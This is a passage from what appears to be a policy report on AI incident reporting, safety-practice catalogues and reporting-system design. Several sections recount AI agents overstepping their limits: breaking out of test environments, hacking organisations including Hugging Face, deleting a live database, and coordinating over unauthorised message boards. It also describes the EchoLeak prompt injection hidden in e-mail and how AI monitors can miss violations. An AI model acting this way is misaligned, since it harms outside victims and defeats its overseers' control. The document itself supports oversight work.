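There is a real risk that trivial reports will overwhelm a shared repository. Dutch hospital inspectors spent so long scoring investigations that they had little time to look for what the events had in common. AI agents produce far more activity than a hospital ward, and much of their odd behaviour is trivial. Bloomberg Government mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices.

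Investigations are also expensive. METR's investigation covered about a week of activity and used about $400,000 of computing, not counting the researchers' time. Fifty of that size would cost $20 million in computing. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a state office or a small developer could not.

Liability is the hardest objection to answer, and Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database thinks it is the main reason companies don't share incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help prosecutors as well as plaintiffs. After the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). In November the attorney general sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over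 its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

Staying silent would probably not have protected OpenAI, since its victim had already gone public. But a developer whose agents misbehaved without affecting anyone outside the company could conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, takes the opposite view of liability. She told Bloomberg Government that a company which reports incidents and learns from others' has evidence that it acted reasonably. That may help a careful company before a jury, but it will not help one whose reports show that it knew about a fault and left it alone. Other developers need those reports most.

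### The case for reporting more

The break-in at Hugging Face weakens the argument about noise as a defence of the present thresholds. Hundreds of agents attacked another company, which neither side in this debate considers trivial. A threshold could be much lower than California's and still exclude the eggs. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that reporting should be mandatory. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies whose systems the agents had breached, and AI firms' own announcements, even though several places already had reporting laws. It proposes, among other things, that reporting cover near misses and incidents during training and testing.

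Reporting may also serve developers' own interests. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Nuclear operators accepted inspections for much the same reason, but only after Three Mile Island showed them how much a competitor's accident could harm them.

Matias and Zhang want to widen the duties in a different direction. The state laws define a frontier model by the computing used to train it, but an agent's danger also depends on how freely it can act, what tools it has and where people use it. The coding agent that deleted a live database on Replit caused no injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so California's law would not have required a report, however powerful the underlying model was. By early 2026 people had deployed hundreds of thousands of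 agent tools, many of which could browse the web or control a computer.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, leave a bigger gap in reporting. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Developers can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so requiring developers to report would yield few reports. Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting should cover everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that turn models into products, and that governments should reduce the burden of reporting.

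They are right about where the incidents will happen, but their plan would be much harder to carry out. California can ask a few large developers why they have reported nothing, but it has no list of the businesses running downloaded models. Many of those businesses would not recognise a reportable incident or keep the logs needed to describe one.

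## Catalogues of AI safety practices

AI developers describe their safeguards more readily than their failures. Shared collections include these descriptions alongside software and guidelines from many other organisations. They do for AI roughly what the guideline clearinghouse did for medicine, but mostly with less checking.

### Entry by popularity

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a public list of tools for making AI trustworthy. A tool can be almost anything that might help, from software to a staff workshop or a technical standard. Anyone can submit one, including the company that sells it. Partners also contribute, including the AI Standards Hub, a British project that supplies standards from its own database (Khullar, *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*).

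Most of the technical tools come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The OECD automatically imports projects that enough users have bookmarked ("stars") and copied to work on ("forks"). It gives the cut-off as the top 1% in one place and the top 10% in another. ChatGPT labels each tool by attributes such as purpose and intended users, and the labels are then reviewed.

Popularity is reasonable evidence that software runs, because a large group of users will find many of the bugs. But people can star a project without using it, so popularity is poor evidence that a fairness measure suits a hospital or a bank. The rule also favours things programmers can download. A good procedure for handling complaints has no stars, so it enters the catalogue only if somebody submits it.

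The OECD says its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but in a disclaimer on the same page it says the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". Both statements could be true if staff check that a description is accurate without checking that the tool works, but few visitors will realise this. The OECD also removes entries that nobody has updated for two years. This clears out abandoned tools, but a vendor can keep a bad method listed by updating its entry.

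The catalogue offers evidence of use in the form of "use cases", in which people describe their experience with a tool. These could be valuable, particularly if they included disappointing experiences. But people submit them voluntarily, and the OECD does not describe any effort to find users who gave up on a tool or to measure what changed for those who kept using it.

Vendors have already used the listing to promote their products. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products, and it called them "approved". Programme developers used the American registry of mental health programmes in the same way.

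### About seven flawed tools out of 18

The most thorough criticism of such tools is *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), which the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, published that December. It examined tools that governments and international organisations publish for measuring or reducing the risks of AI, such as Singapore's testing software and Chile's rules for buying AI. Kaye and Dixon were insiders in this field, since both belong to the OECD's network of AI experts and Dixon helped to draft the OECD's principles for AI.

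A review of 18 tools found "faulty fixes" in 38% of them, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. That is about seven tools, so reclassifying one would change the share by more than five percentage points. A faulty fix was a problematic or ineffective way of evaluating AI systems, particularly for fairness or for explaining their decisions. It might lack the usual quality checks for software, or use a measurement "shown to be unsuitable" outside its original setting. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that some organisations had not thoroughly vetted their tools before introducing them, and that many had not documented how the tools worked.

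The four-fifths rule from American employment law shows how a measurement can fail in a new setting. Regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer selects applicants from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose a developer applies this rule to software that finds 95% of men's tumours and 77% of women's. The ratio is 77/95, or 81%, so the software passes. But it misses 23% of women's tumours, more than four times the 5% it misses in men.

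A developer who trusted that score might release the software without looking further. Kaye and Dixon worry most that bad tools create this kind of false confidence. Their review does not show how often this happens, because they examined the tools' methods and documents rather than the results of using them. They also did not choose the 18 tools at random, so the 38% figure cannot be generalized to the OECD's whole catalogue.

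Some of the methods came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build many of the systems the methods are used to measure. Kaye and Dixon wanted publishers of tools to identify such conflicts of interest. They also suggested adapting an early OECD framework so that anyone running a collection could screen its contents. Biometric Update reports that they asked the OECD to create a definitive best-practice framework and NIST, the American standards agency, to write recommendations for creating and evaluating tools.

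The OECD does not appear to have replied publicly. The main complaint was the lack of a test of whether a method suits its stated purpose, and the OECD's current description of the catalogue mentions no such test. In later comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, the World Privacy Forum was still asking for a "verifiable, repeatable evaluative environment" for these tools.

### What developers write about themselves

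The largest AI companies also publish accounts of their own practices. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

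Because companies answer the same questions, a small developer can compare how larger ones look for risks, secure their models and handle incidents. But a company can answer the questions fully just by describing its procedures. For example, it can explain how its staff attack a new model to find weaknesses without reporting how many serious ones they found or missed.

Companies go into more detail about the most dangerous capabilities in their *frontier safety policies*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that these policies combine tests before release with safety measures planned in advance for each level of danger. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. These policies are more useful than a general statement of good intentions because outsiders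 can hold a company to such a promise.

The paper proposes that China adopt the same model. Chinese authorities plan for emergencies in four phases (prevent, warn, respond and recover) and are still working out how the first two should apply to AI. The paper bases its proposal on how closely the companies' policies match those two phases. Checking this is sensible, but a close match doesn't show that the policies work.

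Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work out good safety practices together. It publishes papers on topics such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 its members also agreed to tell each other privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These private exchanges may well be more valuable than the papers, but outsiders cannot judge them. The founders did not set up inspections like INPO's.

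| Form of sharing | What it describes | What a company can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reports | Procedures for finding and managing risks | How many faults the procedures found or missed |
| Frontier safety policies | Levels of danger and the safeguards planned for each | How often the tests overlook a danger, and whether the safeguards hold |
| Frontier Model Forum papers | Methods that members consider sound | Which members use them, and with what results |

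No published study seems to have measured whether a practice shared in any of these ways reduced incidents at a company that adopted it. OpenAI took part in all three, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. There might have been more break-ins without the documents, so this one does not show that they are useless. But someone who read all the documents in June would not have learned that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

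### Half a million model cards

Researchers have at least measured how far one shared practice, the *model card*, has spread. A model card is a short document that accompanies an AI model and explains what the model is for, how well it performs and how it might fail. Researchers proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face, where developers share models, provides a template. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected every card on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, including those under headings such as bias, limitations and misuse.

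| Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks | 64,116 | 14% |
| With real information in that section | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With different wording from every other card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

In 52,983 cards, the risk section still contained only the template's request to fill it in. *RiskRAG* (2025), a related paper, reports that about 86% of cards mention no risks, but that figure counts the unfilled sections as mentions. If they are not counted as mentions, the figure is 98%. Developers in that study admitted that they focus on the technical parts of a card and often overlook the risks.

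Copying is often reasonable, because someone who makes a slight change to an existing model can keep the original warnings. Popular models also have better cards. Models in the last row of the table averaged about 118,500 downloads, although this is partly because the researchers kept the most downloaded card from each set of duplicates. The typical user is therefore probably better informed than the typical card suggests.

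An earlier snapshot, from October 2022, contained 32,111 cards, and about 13% of them had real information about risks. By 2024 the number of cards with such information had more than doubled, but the total number of cards had grown fourteenfold. Counting all cards would therefore have greatly overstated the uptake of risk reporting.

Rao and colleagues identified 2,863 distinct risks in the cards. Some are specific enough to act on, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), but others, such as "makes mistakes", could apply to nearly any model. They then compared all 37,401 mentions of risk in the cards with 967 risks that researchers had described in earlier work and 869 events in the AI Incident Database. The share for researchers in the first row below is what remains after subtracting the others.

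| Type of risk | Developers' cards | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

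Rao and colleagues conclude that developers have a blind spot about fraud and manipulation, and they are probably right to some extent. One card for a video-generation model warned only that the model "outputs realistic faces", which would not help anyone prevent a deepfake scam.

The gap between 4% and 22% exaggerates the problem. The incidents come from the press, which favours scams over quiet technical failures. Many models on Hugging Face also do narrow jobs, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, so their developers have no reason to mention fraud. And because the comparison counts duplicates, a few much-copied cards strongly affect the developers' column. A fairer comparison would set the warnings for each kind of model against the incidents that kind caused.

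The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract and sort the risks. Its labels matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Ten practices after a bad summer

In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It gives advice on AI agents that get out of control, setting out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It calls these systems "super intelligence", the government's current term.

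Much of the advice is about limiting what agents can do. Developers should give them only the access they need, use each test environment once, block unplanned communication between agents and be able to shut them down quickly. Hoefer notes that after an incident, developers should also keep tamper-resistant logs and look for the root cause.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the definition covers far more than California's reporting law. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition would cover cases like the deleted database on Replit, but if an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies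 count the action as instructed and exclude it. This is almost the reverse of Sean McGregor's suggestion that governments start with security incidents.

The agencies draw heavily on existing guidance for evidence. They link many of the practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations already use to protect ordinary computer systems. Giving a program as little access as possible is an old and sensible rule that developers can follow without waiting for a trial. It is much less certain that the old rules are enough for AI agents. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

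The summer's incidents are a second source of evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites (CyberScoop, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). Experts told CyberScoop that those environments lacked strong technical controls and outside monitoring, both of which federal agencies now recommend.

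An incident can reveal a missing control without showing that the control would have worked. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board, and other agents had already used a German wiki for messages. Blocking unplanned communication is an obvious remedy, but agents that lose one channel may find another.

NIST also collected opinions at a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information among the areas for future work. None of this measures what the ten practices achieve. The NSA (2026) predicted in its announcement that organisations using the guidance "should be better postured" to handle incidents, but gave no supporting figures.

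The advice on monitoring shows why measurements would help. The agencies warn developers against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But CyberScoop reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies do almost exactly that, because people cannot read so much data. Experts told the publication that combining people, technical controls and AI works best. That sounds right, but a company deciding how many people to hire needs to know how much they would add. It could measure this by planting known violations in its records and comparing how many the AI monitor catches alone and with human help.

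Developers will also find it hard to compare results, because the agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria for incident severity and leave a common severity score to future work. American hospitals had the same problem because they defined harm differently.

### Sharing before testing

The best defence of these collections is that the field is young. A catalogue that listed only proven practices would be nearly empty, and nobody else can test a practice that its inventors have not shared. In Tech Policy Press' *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, a speaker who had worked on NIST's AI risk framework said that many questions about how to measure AI's effects are "still unsolved research". Kaye and Dixon largely accept this, and they describe the tools as nascent and want publishers to improve them.

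This is a good reason to list untested tools, but the OECD should still tell users which ones are untested. It could rate the evidence for each tool, as AHRQ's Innovations Exchange did, without removing any.

Leape and Shojania disagreed about how long to wait for evidence before adopting a hospital safety practice. The wait should depend on what happens if a practice fails. If a limit on an agent's access is useless, the developer has lost some convenience. A faulty fairness score is worse, because someone may rely on it to release a system they would otherwise have fixed.

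Fairness tools are easy to test. A tester could build 100 models, put a known bias into half of them, and count how many the tool correctly identifies as biased or unbiased. The OECD could publish the result next to the tool's number of stars.

Controls on agents are harder to test, but the large number of test runs helps. Suppose agents break out of their bounds in 1% of runs and a new control would halve that rate. A developer would need roughly 4,700 runs with the control and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs may be feasible for companies whose own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes could have happened in one summer. The runs without the control would have to take place in a simulated internet, so that escaped agents could not reach real companies.

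The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but about 700 agents joined a single attack on Hugging Face, which is closer to one event than to 700. Developers would therefore have to assign whole groups of agents to one setup or the other, and they would need many groups.

Other developers could repeat such a test only if the published practice stated exactly how to set up the control, what it should prevent and how to count failures. They would also need to hear from those who tried the control and gave it up.

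Hoefer hopes that a growing body of incident reports will show which safeguards catch recurring failures. The reports would have to record which safeguards were in place and how they performed, which the Agent Incident Registry usually could not establish. Someone would also have to count the runs in which nothing went wrong, because a safeguard that nearly every developer uses will appear in nearly every incident report, even if it prevents most incidents.

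## How to design AI repositories that lead to learning

Even a large collection of incident reports cannot show how many runs went without incident, and a statistical count is a poor way to discover a failure that nobody expected. Whoever builds an AI repository therefore has to decide what it is for. Governments have settled little so far. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's rules.

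### Seven choices and three purposes

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries, from dams to pesticides, and identified seven choices that any reporting system has to make:

1. Its goal, which can be to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable.
2. Who submits reports and who receives them.
3. Whether it covers safety, security or people's rights.
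4. How close to harm an event must come before it counts.
5. Whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory.
6. Whether everyone, only the recipient or nobody knows who reported.
7. What the recipient does next, such as publishing a warning, ordering an audit or imposing a fine.

The fourth choice has four levels. For example, if a coding agent has permission to delete data that it only needs to read, that permission is a hazard. Connecting the agent to a live database creates a situation in which the hazard can do damage. If the agent tries to delete the data, the attempt is a near miss if a confirmation step stops it and a harm event if nothing does.

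Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will report as little as it can. Learning also includes both estimating how often failures happen and finding new kinds of failure, which need different data.

| Choice | To estimate rates | To find new hazards | To assign blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies cases | Reviewers, from a random sample | Staff, users, researchers | The company |
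| Who receives them | A body that publishes statistics | A body that cannot punish | A regulator |
| Types covered | A fixed list | Anything surprising | Whatever the law names |
| Closeness to harm | A fixed definition | Hazards and near misses too | Mostly serious harm |
| Obligation | Mandatory access to records | Mostly voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Irrelevant | Confidential | Known |
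| Next step | Publish rates | Warn other developers | Investigate and penalise |

A system built for one of these purposes usually does badly at the others. A random sample of 5,000 agent runs has only a 0.5% chance of including a failure that happens once in a million runs. An engineer who notices such a failure might report it, but engineers' reports, like pilots', can't be used to estimate how often failures happen.

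Reports to regulators can still make people safer. Wei and Heim cite Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. So mandatory reporting may change companies' behaviour, but companies will look for gaps in the definition of what they must report.

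### What the main proposals would collect

GovAI published its brief two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents.
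5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, legal protections that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

This is the most complete proposal for the largest developers, and its last item covers the stage that Dutch hospital inspectors left out when they scored investigations. But even when reporting is mandatory, somebody has to notice an incident before reporting it, so these rules would not show how often agents misbehave.

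*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a broader system. The law would require companies to report specified incidents, other organisations and individuals could report voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the paper, also recommends a standard set of facts for every report, an independent investigation agency and automatic collection of technical data.

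Reasonable evidence supports using several reporting channels. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of the collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. AI repositories are unlikely to reach 91%, because a collision with wildlife is much harder to overlook than bad advice from a chatbot.

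Reporting channels also have to be in the places where people already complain. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A government hotline for AI would probably miss most complaints unless the companies that run chatbots passed them on. Companies also can't rely on software to detect every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

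A report also has to contain enough to explain the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* traces incidents to three kinds of cause: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent handled information or chose its actions. To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of evidence:

- **Activity logs** record everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning.
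- **System documentation** covers the exact version, recent changes and, for serious cases, access to the model itself.
- **Tool records** show what the agent could reach, what it tried to do and which errors came back.

The paper applies this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an e-mail could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public notices described the attack but did not explain why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have mistaken them for the user's, or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. These errors might need different remedies, and only the assistant's logs and written reasoning could help tell them apart. Even these records may mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

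Most of this material is too sensitive to put in a routine report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore suggests that developers submit redacted logs and basic facts, and keep the complete records for investigators. The storage period matters. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. A 30-day limit would have meant that the records of its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police were deleted before anyone looked at them.

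Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template allows for how little reporters know at first. Reporters file an initial report, then follow-ups and a final report under the same number, and mark facts such as dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. They describe the system's behavior before suggesting causes. This sensibly allows early warnings without forcing reporters to guess. The template fits near misses awkwardly, though, because it lists seven kinds of harm and "other" but has no option for "none".

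### The dispute over near misses

GovAI wants to make near-miss reports compulsory, but the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own safety body, disagrees. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary channels, that broad definitions would make important reports harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society has a similar view of near misses, and told Bloomberg Government that the duty to report should cover events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure.

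The Forum says its members' private exchanges produced "concrete safety and security improvements" in their first year, but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found that the details of how companies used the arrangement were unclear. In May 2026, the month the Forum published its brief, OpenAI, a Forum member, noticed its agents' irregular activity and apparently told nobody outside the company.

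Much of the disagreement goes away if developers report rare near misses individually and common ones as totals. A developer could report, within days, any case where an agent left its test environment, disabled a monitor or acted on an outsider's system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt. It could submit totals for lesser events every three months.

Those triggers are facts a developer can observe. Under California's law, by contrast, deception is reportable only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that this requires a developer to know whether the risk is higher before filing the report that would help to find out.

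### A design and its evidence

A workable design needs a separate part for each of the three purposes, and a practice repository that uses the same measurements. None of these features has been proven to prevent AI incidents. Evidence from other fields supports some of them, but others are conjecture.

| Feature | Best support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of logs | Hospital record reviews find harm that staff never reported | Evidence elsewhere |
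| Near-miss reports | Several industries collect them, and OpenAI's agents gave signs before July | Some evidence |
| Protected reports | Air traffic controllers reported more once they had protection, but a rail scheme struggled | Mixed evidence |
| Independent investigation | METR and Redwood corrected the first account of the Hugging Face attack | One AI case |
| Follow-up checks | Nuclear plants improved under inspection, with no comparison group | Some evidence |
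| Registering tests in advance | Complete records of nudge trials showed a sixth of the published effect | Evidence elsewhere |
| Listing failed attempts | A health repository tried it, with unknown results | Conjecture |
| Conditions of use | D.A.R.E. moved lessons to an age group in which an earlier version had failed | Conjecture |
| Expiry dates | AI models change quickly | Conjecture |
| Staggered adoption | It revealed that English hospitals were already improving | Evidence elsewhere |

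### Estimating what two sources miss

Before building anything new, repositories could estimate how much they already miss by comparing their lists. Suppose one source finds 60 incidents, another finds 50, and 15 appear in both. The calculation that estimated the English hospital's missed incidents gives a total of

$$\frac{60 \times 50}{15} = 200.$$

The two sources hold 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 distinct incidents, about half of the estimated total. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 130 to 270.

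As at the hospital, the true total is probably higher, in this case because famous incidents tend to appear on every list. Suppose there are really 350 incidents, 50 famous and 300 obscure.

| | Happened | First source | Second source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Obscure | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| All | 350 | 60 | 50 | 15 |

Within each group, the sources find cases independently, and the totals are still 60, 50 and 15. The formula therefore still gives 200, but the true number is 350, and the sources cover only 27% of it. Famous cases supply 12 of the 15 matches, so the sources appear to overlap more, and therefore to cover more, than they do for ordinary incidents.

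Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answers, 50 and 300. An analyst could group real incidents by how many newspapers covered them. But the estimate of 300 for obscure cases depends on three matches, and with two it would be 450.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens when few cases match because one source covers mainly security flaws and the other mainly scams, or when editors fail to recognise two entries as the same event. Comparing the MIT tracker with the AI Incident Database would be uninformative because the database is the tracker's only source, and the OECD monitor also relies on the press. Court records or customer complaints would make a better second source, although no comparison can count incidents that could never have appeared in either source.

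### Random samples of agents' logs

For events that leave a trace in a developer's logs, checking a random sample of the logs avoids most of this guesswork. Matias and Zhang describe searches that developers made after the Hugging Face break-in, which found incidents they had missed. But searching for suspicious activity does not show how often such incidents occur.

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs in a month, and its automatic monitor flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged runs and find 50 incidents, which implies about 1,000 among all the flagged runs. They also check 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged runs and find two, which implies another 990. The monitor therefore caught about half of the incidents.

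Because the second figure rests on only two cases, the number of unflagged incidents could plausibly be from about 100 to 3,600. Checking 10,000 unflagged runs and finding ten incidents would narrow this to roughly 500 to 1,800. At 20 minutes a run, reviewing the original 2,500 would take five people a month. A large developer could manage that, but long runs would take more time, and reviewers would probably need AI to help. They could test the AI by hiding known violations in the sample.

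An outside body should choose the runs, since a developer could pick harmless ones. A dishonest developer might also leave some runs off the list, so auditors would have to check it against records of computing use. They would have to take the sample before the logs expire. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, so a sample could cover their runs only if the customers kept their own logs.

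Companies will object that logs contain trade secrets and private conversations. Reviewers could address much of this concern by working on the company's premises and taking away only totals. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised data, so removing names is not enough by itself.

### Protecting the report but not the conduct

Sampling is useful for counting familiar failures, while a confidential channel lets employees, customers and researchers report unusual events they think somebody should know about. In American aviation, such reports go to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. Confidential reports about AI would likewise need to go to a body separate from the attorney general and from any agency that buys or restricts AI.

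People may not use a system copied from NASA's. The railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined and that some left because they thought it ineffective. They also say that competition may discourage AI developers from sharing, and that the unions that help run some aviation programmes hardly exist in the AI industry. Whoever runs a new system would have to show quickly that its warnings lead to fixes.

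Legal protection would probably encourage reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. These are stated intentions rather than observed behavior, but they fit the fear of lawsuits that deters AI companies from reporting.

A safe harbour could bar courts and regulators from using the report but leave them free to investigate the event using other evidence. Victims could still sue. To qualify, a developer would have to report promptly, warn anyone affected and preserve its logs. The requirement to preserve logs is important because, as Wei and Heim point out, firms that fear litigation sometimes keep fewer records, and a company that could avoid liability by deleting logs would have little need for a safe harbour. It is uncertain whether these terms would persuade many companies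 to be candid, so there is good reason to follow GovAI's advice and start with a pilot.

Companies would still have to report serious harm to a regulator under a separate rule. Telling other companies about an event in confidence should neither create that duty nor satisfy it. This addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about sharing, while preventing members from keeping a grave incident among themselves.

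Reporting could easily require too much paperwork. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A single form sent to a single address would avoid this. The Coast Guard's National Response Center already works this way for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies, passing each report to the right agency. AI developers could send a short notice first and the analysis after they have contained the problem.

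Vague rules can also let companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers answered unclear demands for documents about defects by denying that the faults concerned safety. One manufacturer later issued a recall for those same faults. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a formal risk assessment triggers a report, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, so they want minimum requirements for assessments.

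### Investigations that end with a test

Confidential reports and samples would produce far more cases than anyone could investigate in depth. An independent board could take the cases with the most serious potential consequences, plus a few chosen at random from the rest, so that it did not study only dramatic events. It should be able to question staff and, unlike METR and Redwood at OpenAI, to examine the safeguards and assess the developer's own response. Wei and Heim say companies are more willing to cooperate with the National Transportation Safety Board because it has no regulatory power.

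Publishing a board's findings could expose trade secrets or help attackers. When to publish depends on the type of failure. A developer can patch a software vulnerability, so it makes sense to tell the affected companies first and publish later. A tendency to ignore instructions can't be patched in the same way and gives attackers less to use, so other developers should hear about it promptly. In both cases, the board could publish the cause and remedy while keeping the model's internal details confidential.

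Every recommendation would then need a deadline and a named person to carry it out. The board would send the lesson to other developers, and each would reply that it had acted, that the lesson did not apply, or that it disagreed, with reasons. Inspectors would check a random sample of the replies. Nuclear operators face inspections like these, but the FAA had no duty to answer the controllers who wanted to move a helicopter route.

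Incidents are easier to replay in AI than in aviation or medicine. If a developer has kept the model version, settings and tools, an inspector can replay an incident many times in a sealed copy of the environment. Suppose an agent deletes a database in 20 of 100 replays without a new safeguard and in one of 100 with it. That is much better evidence that the safeguard works than a written assurance that it exists. The agent might behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test, so inspectors should also check whether the failure becomes rarer in later samples of real logs.

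### Practices with their failures attached

A practice repository could use the same samples to find out which safeguards work. Before testing a safeguard, a developer would register it, along with the failures it should prevent, the number of test runs and the date the results are due. The repository would publish the results whether or not the safeguard worked, and mark missing results as overdue.

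If 40 teams each test a useless safeguard, about one will find a significant benefit by luck. Without registration, the repository might list only that team's success, and readers wouldn't see the other 39 tests. Registration would bring in the reports of failed attempts that AHRQ's Innovations Exchange invited but gave people little reason to send.

Developers may not want rivals to know what they are testing. The repository could keep a registration sealed for a year, as long as it recorded the date and included the test in a public count. A developer might cheat by running the test first and registering it only if it worked, but an auditor with access to the logs could check for this by comparing the test date with the registration date.

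Each entry should also state the conditions under which the safeguard worked: the model, its tools and permissions, how long it ran and who monitored it. A company can learn little about agents with internet access from a limit that held for agents without it. Users should be able to see where a safeguard failed and which settings nobody has tried.

These facts go out of date when developers release new models. An entry could expire after a year, or sooner if a major new model appears. Only a new test should renew it, whereas the OECD's catalogue lets an edited description do so. Expired entries should stay visible with a warning, because an old safeguard may still be the best available. The one-year limit is a guess, and the repository's operators could adjust it once they know how often safeguards fail their second test.

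Companies that want to adopt a promising safeguard could do so in a random order. For example, 30 companies that use the same coding agent could start in groups of ten, in January, April and July. Suppose that by the end of March, incidents have fallen from 10 to 6 per 10,000 runs in the first group, and from 10 to 8 among the companies still waiting, perhaps because the developer improved the model. The safeguard would then account for about half of the first group's improvement.

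The businesses would have to measure incidents by sampling logs, because staff may also report more incidents just after installing a safeguard. Ten businesses in a group may still be too few if incidents are rare or cluster in one firm. Nobody should delay an urgent repair for an experiment. A staggered start suits safeguards that are expensive or have uncertain benefits, especially when a supplier could not install them everywhere at once.

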